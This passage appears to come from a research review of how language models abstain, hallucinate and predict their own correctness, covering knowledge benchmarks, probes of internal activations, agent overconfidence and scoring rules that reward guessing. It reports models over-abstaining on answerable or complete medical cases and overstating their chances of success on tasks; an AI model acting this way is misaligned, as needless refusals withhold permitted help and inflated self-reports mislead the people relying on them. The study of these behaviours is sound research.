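The test is mainly useful if models respond to rare real concepts as they do to invented ones, because few users ask about invented concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry". Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those on rare concepts and 0.32 with those on common ones. The test's main weakness is how it defines "invented". Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a term coined later would count as invented, and a model that explained it correctly would be marked wrong.

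### Facts a model may or may not know

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 questions that all have answers but are hard enough that no model knows them all. The questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search, so the test measures what they have stored.

The benchmark has two measures of error. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing added or taken away for declining. The hallucination rate is

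wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined),

which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In early November 2026, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, was 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Its net score was 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its share of right answers and w its share of wrong ones, then

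a − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 × (1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 0.59 and w ≈ 0.05. It was wrong on only about 5% of the questions. The next table shows the two models side by side, counting partly right answers as declined.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Selective risk | 24% | 7% |
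| Net score | 46 | 54 |

With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5L. Claude leads only when L is below roughly 0.5. At L = 3, Claude scores 2 and Gemini about 45.

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own because a model can lower it simply by declining to answer. A model that knew almost nothing but declined 99% of the questions it didn't know would have a rate of 1%. The lowest rate among the current leaders is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from Carbon. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46. Together, these figures mean that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to about half or more. Conversely, a model that answered 95% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on the rest would have a rate of 100%, although only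 5% of its answers would be errors.

Models have improved quickly on this test. At its launch in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33. The later rise to 54, in November, understates the improvement, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Better knowledge explains only part of the change. When the test began, the lowest hallucination rate was about 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times that, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% reflects a large change in how often the model declines to answer.

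Any training on the questions that Artificial Analysis published doesn't seem to have distorted the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. A more serious limitation is that every question is clear and has an answer. The test measures whether a model recognizes that it doesn't know a fact, and a model that does this well may still accept a false premise. The questions are also unusually hard, so an error rate of 22% here doesn't mean that 22% of everyday answers are wrong.

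### A flawed question or a missing ability

A model that declines to answer may still misidentify the reason. Ren and colleagues gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions from UA-Bench, which separates defective questions from sound ones a model can't answer. Each model had to answer the question, label it as ambiguous or incomplete, or state that it was sound but beyond the model's ability. The researchers calculated an F1 score from 0 to 100 for each label.

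Most models were better at recognizing flawed questions than their own limits. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 on recognizing flawed questions and 29 on recognizing its own limits, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4. One question was about a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know the answer often called the question vague.

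Reasoning had a large but uneven effect. On maths problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for recognizing its own limits and the reasoning version scored 0.0, though both solved about 80% of the answerable problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so it attributes its failures to the question. This can't be true of all reasoning models, because GPT-5 mini had the highest score on the same measure, 89.5. On factual questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 55 to 65.

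These scores may also reward over-abstention. If a model declines a sound question, there is no answer to mark, so the question counts as one it failed. The model then gets credit for recognizing a limit even if it would have answered correctly, and the only penalty is lower accuracy. This probably happened to some extent, since models got more factual questions right when Ren and colleagues made them answer everything. UA-Bench also leaves out questions that are both flawed and too difficult, where a model may lack the skill to notice the flaw.

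### Medical questions with something missing

Several groups have tested whether models notice when medical questions lack key information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to delete key details from medical exam questions, then added an option to abstain. Adding the option changed the models' behaviour much more than deleting the details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

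Human annotators reviewed some of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was right in 77.55% of them. Measured against their judgements, the model had a recall of 13.16% and a precision of 71.43%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstained unnecessarily but often failed to abstain when it should have. The first claim is doubtful. The three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which abstaining was right for 38 and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. Choosing seven questions at random would give an average of 5.4 correct abstentions, so on this evidence the model's abstentions were no better than chance.

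*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test on psychiatric cases, also uses expert judgment as the standard. Most models gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete, even though the instructions allowed them to abstain. Mistral-3.1-24B made this error less often, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information. Models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other, which would be expected if they differed mainly in caution rather than in their ability to tell complete cases from incomplete ones.

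Giving a model more information can make it less likely to abstain when it should. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) contains 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record doesn't state. Claude Sonnet abstained on 93% of them when it had only the last visit and on 75% when it had the full record. The other three models' abstention rates fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. A long record probably contains more details that resemble an answer. Models should abstain on every question in this part of the test, so the scores don't measure how often they abstain when they should answer.

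The wording of the abstention option also affects how often a model abstains. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained in over 50% of cases with no right answer under one wording, but in only 25% when the option read "I don't know". If a change of wording can halve the rate, a single test can't establish how well a model recognizes its limits. A model's confidence may not show that the right answer is missing either. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models often chose wrong answers with high confidence after researchers removed the right one.

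*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues that in medicine, a single "abstain" option combines two different decisions: asking for more patient data and handing the case to a clinician. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about questions in general.

### Taking away the right answer

A paired test can separate a model's general tendency to abstain from its ability to recognize when it should. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with one right answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model with only a general tendency to abstain would do so equally often in both versions, while one that recognizes that the right answer is missing would abstain much more in the second.

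Wilcox and colleagues tested eight recent models three times on each version. When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives approximate results for these two and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, calculated from their reported accuracy and abstention rates.

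| Model | Right answer present: right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answer removed: wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count all of Astra's abstentions in the first version as false abstentions, which seems too harsh. Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, compared with 58% for Sol, so it probably avoided many errors by abstaining.

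The results on the second version, which removed the right answer, are more worrying. Astra chose a wrong answer for 26% of the questions, up from 3%, so it must often have replaced a right answer with a false one once the right one was removed. Choosing the best available option is closed-world behavior, much like softmax dividing its probability among known labels. But no expert checked the questions, and some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

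### When a model can search

Web search lets a model look up missing facts and so answer more questions, but it can also make the model abstain less often when it should. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the share of answerable questions the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But they abstained less often on the unanswerable ones, a relative decline that Xie and colleagues calculated as 12.8%.

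For most models, the harm was smaller than this average. One small model, Hermes3-3B, abstained on 61% of unanswerable questions without search and only 28% with it. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

Models did worst on questions with missing information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. They abstained on 28% of these without search and 22% with it. Searching can't reveal which Georgia the user means, but it returns pages with a plausible answer. When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

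Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more when the retrieved pages included evidence that a question was unanswerable. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped chatbots reject invented terms, probably because it found no matches. Concluding from an empty search that a term doesn't exist relies on a closed-world assumption. This is reasonable for a supposedly famous battle but risky for a rare disease or a term from a language with few web pages.

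### Who decides what is out of scope

In all these tests, the designers chose the queries and the rule for when to abstain before any model answered. Some deleted a detail or a right answer, while others invented a term. UA-Bench and AA-Omniscience use each model's own failures to identify what it doesn't know, but their designers still selected the questions and fixed the correct answers. The results therefore show how models handle kinds of ignorance that a tester has already thought of.

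Testers can also be wrong about which questions a model should abstain from. Annotators for Machcha and colleagues disagreed with the testers' judgment on more than a fifth of the altered questions they reviewed. Tests that offer an explicit option to abstain also give the model a hint that a real user wouldn't. Tests with open-ended replies avoid this, but most of them depend on another language model to recognize an abstention.

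Answers to ordinary questions may need a caveat that the user didn't ask for. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The fact-checkers could spot this because they had worked out the correct answers beforehand. A user who doesn't know that the rules differ has no reason to say where they live, or to doubt an answer that doesn't mention the differences.

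## Evidence from inside models that they register what they know

When a chatbot invents an answer, it may have no internal sign that the question is beyond it, or it may have one that doesn't affect the reply. Researchers can't tell which from the replies alone, so they examine the numbers the model computes before it replies, or ask it to predict whether it will answer correctly. If there is a usable signal, a separate program could use it to decide when the model shouldn't answer.

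### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early evidence that language models with up to 52 billion parameters register what they know. For a measure called P(True), the model answers a question and then estimates the probability that its answer is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", it uses the question alone to estimate its chance of answering correctly. To train the model to estimate P(IK), they had it answer each trivia question 30 times and taught it to predict the share of right answers.

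P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions and changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model put its chance of success at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%. The predictions were mostly weaker on other kinds of task. The table shows the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest.

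| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration was also worse after training on trivia alone. The model gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including those it could complete. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.431. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time would score 0.25.

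A model could predict its success just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions seem to depend partly on what that particular model knows. But the researchers had retrained both models in full to make these predictions, which leaves open whether the models registered what they knew before that training.

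Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, addressed this by leaving the models unchanged. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside it, just after it had read a question and before it wrote anything. They then averaged the activations for questions it went on to get right (μ₁) and wrong (μ₀). The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the space of activations, and a new question with activations h has the score

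(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the question lies on the "right answer" side. A simple classifier of this kind, which reads activations without altering the model, is called a probe.

Researchers used trivia questions to find a direction in the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They then tested it on other subjects. It predicted success better than the models' stated confidence, with an AUROC at least 5 points higher on questions about which country a city is in and 10 points higher on questions about famous people's birth years. It also beat programs that predicted success from the wording of the question. Those programs did slightly better on trivia but much worse on the new subjects, which suggests that the activations hold information about the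 model that the wording lacks. About 160 example questions were enough to find a useful direction.

The direction's AUROC was close to chance on maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. However, the same direction was by far the best method on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so the divide may instead be between one-step and multi-step problems. When a model has just read a multi-step problem, its success depends on steps it hasn't yet taken.

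A probe trained on maths may do better. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores between 0.121 and 0.157 for probes that predicted whether Qwen3 models would solve maths problems. These scores are hard to judge without the models' success rates. If a model is right 86% of the time, a forecast that always gives it an 86% chance of success scores 0.12. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites earlier research in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. The paper's own direction, based on 50 examples, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693.

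*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its statement is true. If so, a probe should detect a gap in knowledge more easily than a learned error, because repeating a learned error also involves recall.

### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that responds to gaps in its knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

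"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested two Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

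To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. They replaced the activations x at the end of the name, and at the markers that follow the question, with

x + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also made the model decline a question about a well-known player. Boosting the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. When they removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

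The features also changed how the model retrieved facts. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Boosting the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even for people the model had learned about.

These experiments establish causation, not just correlation, but the boost was large, about twice the size of the activations. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes". The models in Jung and Gonen's test had done better when asked directly whether a term existed.

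### How familiarity switches off a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, while features for known people and topics suppress it. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name.

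The mechanism can misfire, because familiarity with a name doesn't guarantee knowledge of a particular fact. The researchers' example was a request to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The request activates the "can't answer" features, as any question does.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it also activates the "known" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's does.
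3. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't reliably recall one of Karpathy's papers.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model completes the sentence with something plausible. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

Haiku declined to answer about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The model treats some knowledge of a subject as complete knowledge, the same error that made the partial completeness assumption fail for Curie's citizenships.

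Interventions supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known" features for Michael Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features strongly enough in the Karpathy case, it declined to name a paper. But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. They also studied only a few prompts, which they chose themselves, so these cases don't show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

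### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining on a larger scale in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

Researchers measured whether a model favored answering or abstaining just before it produced its first word. A model scores every possible next word, so they took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Don't" in "Don't know". A positive margin means that the top answer word scored higher. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

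The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91. But it was also positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases a failure of control and not of knowledge, which is a stronger claim than an average can support. The mean AUROC was 0.81, so the margins for the two kinds of question overlap, and the model may have had no sign of a problem in some of these cases.

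To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head and on each MLP sublayer, the other main building block of these models. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every gate towards open, and in another towards closed. They label components whose gates stayed open despite the push to close "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open "abstention-promoting". Together these components make up the circuit, which typically included about 5% of a model's components. The commitment-promoting components tend to act in earlier layers, so they conclude that a preference for answering builds up early and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

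These labels are misleading. A component that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes towards abstaining on unanswerable ones would be labelled "commitment-promoting", because the procedure would keep its gate open for lowering the margin where it should be low. This may explain why removing the "commitment-promoting" components made the models answer more often and reduced the AUROC by 0.17, a result Nguyen and colleagues found counterintuitive.

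The "abstention-promoting" components seem to make the model more cautious about all questions, not just unanswerable ones. Strengthening them cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing them barely changed the AUROC.

Nguyen and colleagues got a stronger practical result when they trained a small network to decide whether to abstain, using only the circuit's contributions to the margin. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, and unnecessary abstentions fell to 12.7%. Training the same kind of network on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did not improve accuracy. The models therefore contained information about unanswerable questions that their replies did not fully use. An existing detector that reads all the activations reached 79%, so finding the circuit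 was less important for using this information. On two new datasets, the circuit-based network still improved accuracy by about 7 points.

This finding differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and familiarity overrides it. The two findings don't clearly conflict, because they come from different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

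### When repeated answers agree on an error

Users of most commercial models can't see activations, but they can ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A program collects a number of answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

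semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If five of ten answers are "Lyon", three are "Nice" and two are "Lille", the entropy is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Kalai would have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, so this method would have detected the error.

Like the agreement score in conformal abstention, entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. Qwen3 4B had almost zero entropy on many trivia questions, including some it answered wrongly.

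Such ties limit how safe the system can be. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions have an entropy of zero and the model gets eight of them wrong. Even the strictest threshold that allows any answers accepts all 40, so selective risk can't fall below 20%. The operator can reach a target of 5% only by declining every question. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based methods could not bring selective risk down to 15% at any useful coverage.

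Phillips and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right, and it could distinguish between some questions with identical semantic entropy. Neither method was better for every model. On trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.813 for the probe, but for Qwen the probe scored higher, at 0.888 to 0.844. Combining the two usually gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage, and it lowered the risk floor for Ministral. However, adding the probe did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its risk targets on the hardest medical questions. Unlike repeated sampling, the probe also has to be trained on questions with known answers.

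Developers can also try to build better self-assessment into the model. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by training models to compare sound and flawed reasoning.

### Predicting success at a task

Models that carry out tasks through many actions, called agents, need to judge their skills as well as their knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

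More recent tests show the same bias. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and predicted whether they would succeed. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the models predicted less success, but their actual success fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their general skill at a described task were also comparatively unreliable, and that performance varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset.

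Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects overconfidence. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could fulfil about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which contracts it could fulfil would average 50 cents per contract offered.

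By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do, though that ability had not improved. All the models still predicted success rates above 50% after failing half the time. Their decisions were reasonable given these estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment so that the models could not solve a task before making their predictions.

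Working on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates either. In a separate experiment on longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before and after the work on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. The copy estimating before the work saw the task and the existing code, and the copy estimating afterward also saw the finished change.

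| Model | Actual success | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished work helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

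Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their estimated chances of success fell as they worked, with Claude's average dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two abilities that such averages mix together: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling a successful attempt from a failing attempt at the same task. A small Qwen2.5 agent working on simulated household tasks was good at the first, with an AUROC of 0.825 in the opening steps. At the second, its AUROC over all steps was 0.651, lower than the 0.750 achieved by a rule based only on how many steps the agent had taken. The rule presumably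 did better because failing attempts take more steps.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs. For Claude and Gemini, this may also have improved the ranking of tasks, though the evidence is weak. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for successful and failed work by almost the same amount. Rescaling GPT's original estimates to match known results gave much better calibration than the bug-finding prompt. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking, and because GPT's estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, most tasks end up with an estimate close to the average success rate of 35%. An operator would learn how often the agent fails, but very little about which work to check.

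## Experiments on training and scoring models to abstain

Language models often contain information about their likely errors that isn't reflected in their replies. Developers can try to make models use this information by changing how answers are scored in tests that compare models and how they are rewarded in training.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best policy, whatever the model believes. If the question has a right answer, at least one candidate has a probability above zero of being right, and giving it earns more on average than abstaining. In an earlier version of the paper, they imagine a model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a model B that is identical except that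 it guesses whenever A is unsure. B gets the higher score, so a developer who selects models by score would choose B even though it hallucinates.

To see how common such scoring is, they examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards, most of them as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Replying "I don't know" may therefore score lower than inventing an answer.

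Ten tests chosen for their influence don't represent all tests. Some less prominent ones reward abstention, and AA-Omniscience deducts points for errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that extra tests of this kind change little as long as the best-known scores favour guessing. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have zero calibration error.

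### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They set the penalty L for a wrong answer to 0, 1, 3 or 9. In the prompt, they expressed the last three as credit for abstaining (50%, 75% and 90%), which creates the same incentive. For L = 0, they told the model to make its best guess.

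The experiment tested whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a remedy for hallucination. The remedy was a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the prompt stated a penalty of zero, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table shows average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

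| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. Across the four models, it removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right one, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it. With a stated rule, the check improved the score at every penalty.

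Kalai and colleagues report that without the check, abstention also rose with the stated penalty in all but one case. These abstentions were not random. GPT-5 was right about half the time when told to guess, so it would have scored about 0 at L = 1 if it had answered everything. Abstaining at random can only move a score towards zero, but GPT-5 scored 0.18. The same comparison favours the other three models, though only narrowly for Gemini.

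At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than 25% of a model's answers were wrong, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At L = 9, more than 10% were wrong. The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, either because they overestimated their chances of being right or because they didn't apply the rule to their estimates.

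A smaller comparison gives better evidence that one model recognized its gaps. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini again answered nearly everything and got more right, at 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's errors rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess, so it had mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong.

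Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a model has to judge the stakes itself. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the benchmark excludes questions with false premises or missing details. The experiment changed only the prompt and the scoring, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if developers had trained it under open rubrics from the start.

### Fixed credit for "No Answer"

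Most experiments that change a model's training use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The simplest way to encourage the model to abstain is to award a fixed number of points whenever it does.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain from unanswerable questions about facts that change over time. One question was who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. She was not married then, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. In training, "No Answer" earned 1 point if the question was unanswerable and nothing if it was answerable. An answer earned up to 2 points if it matched the correct one and nothing if the question was unanswerable.

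Unlike an open rubric, this reward gives credit for abstaining only when a question is unanswerable. If the question has an answer that the model doesn't know, abstaining gets no reward and a guess might get some, just as under right-or-wrong scoring, so the model has no incentive to recognize its own ignorance.

The mix of questions also affects whether the reward favors answering or abstaining. Suppose a model cannot yet tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones and gives exact answers to a share r of the answerable ones. In the original data, 12.4% of questions were unanswerable, so always abstaining scores an average of 0.124 points per question and always answering scores 0.876 × 2r. Answering therefore scores higher once r exceeds about 7%. If half the questions are unanswerable, r must exceed 50%. This fits the experiments, in which the model rarely abstained with the original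 mix and always abstained with the even mix.

With the original mix, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did learn to answer, giving exact answers to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o. On the easier set, it also recognized more unanswerable questions than a version trained only to imitate correct replies, but on the harder set it almost stopped abstaining.

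### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another option is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being calibrated. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. One suitable reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)².

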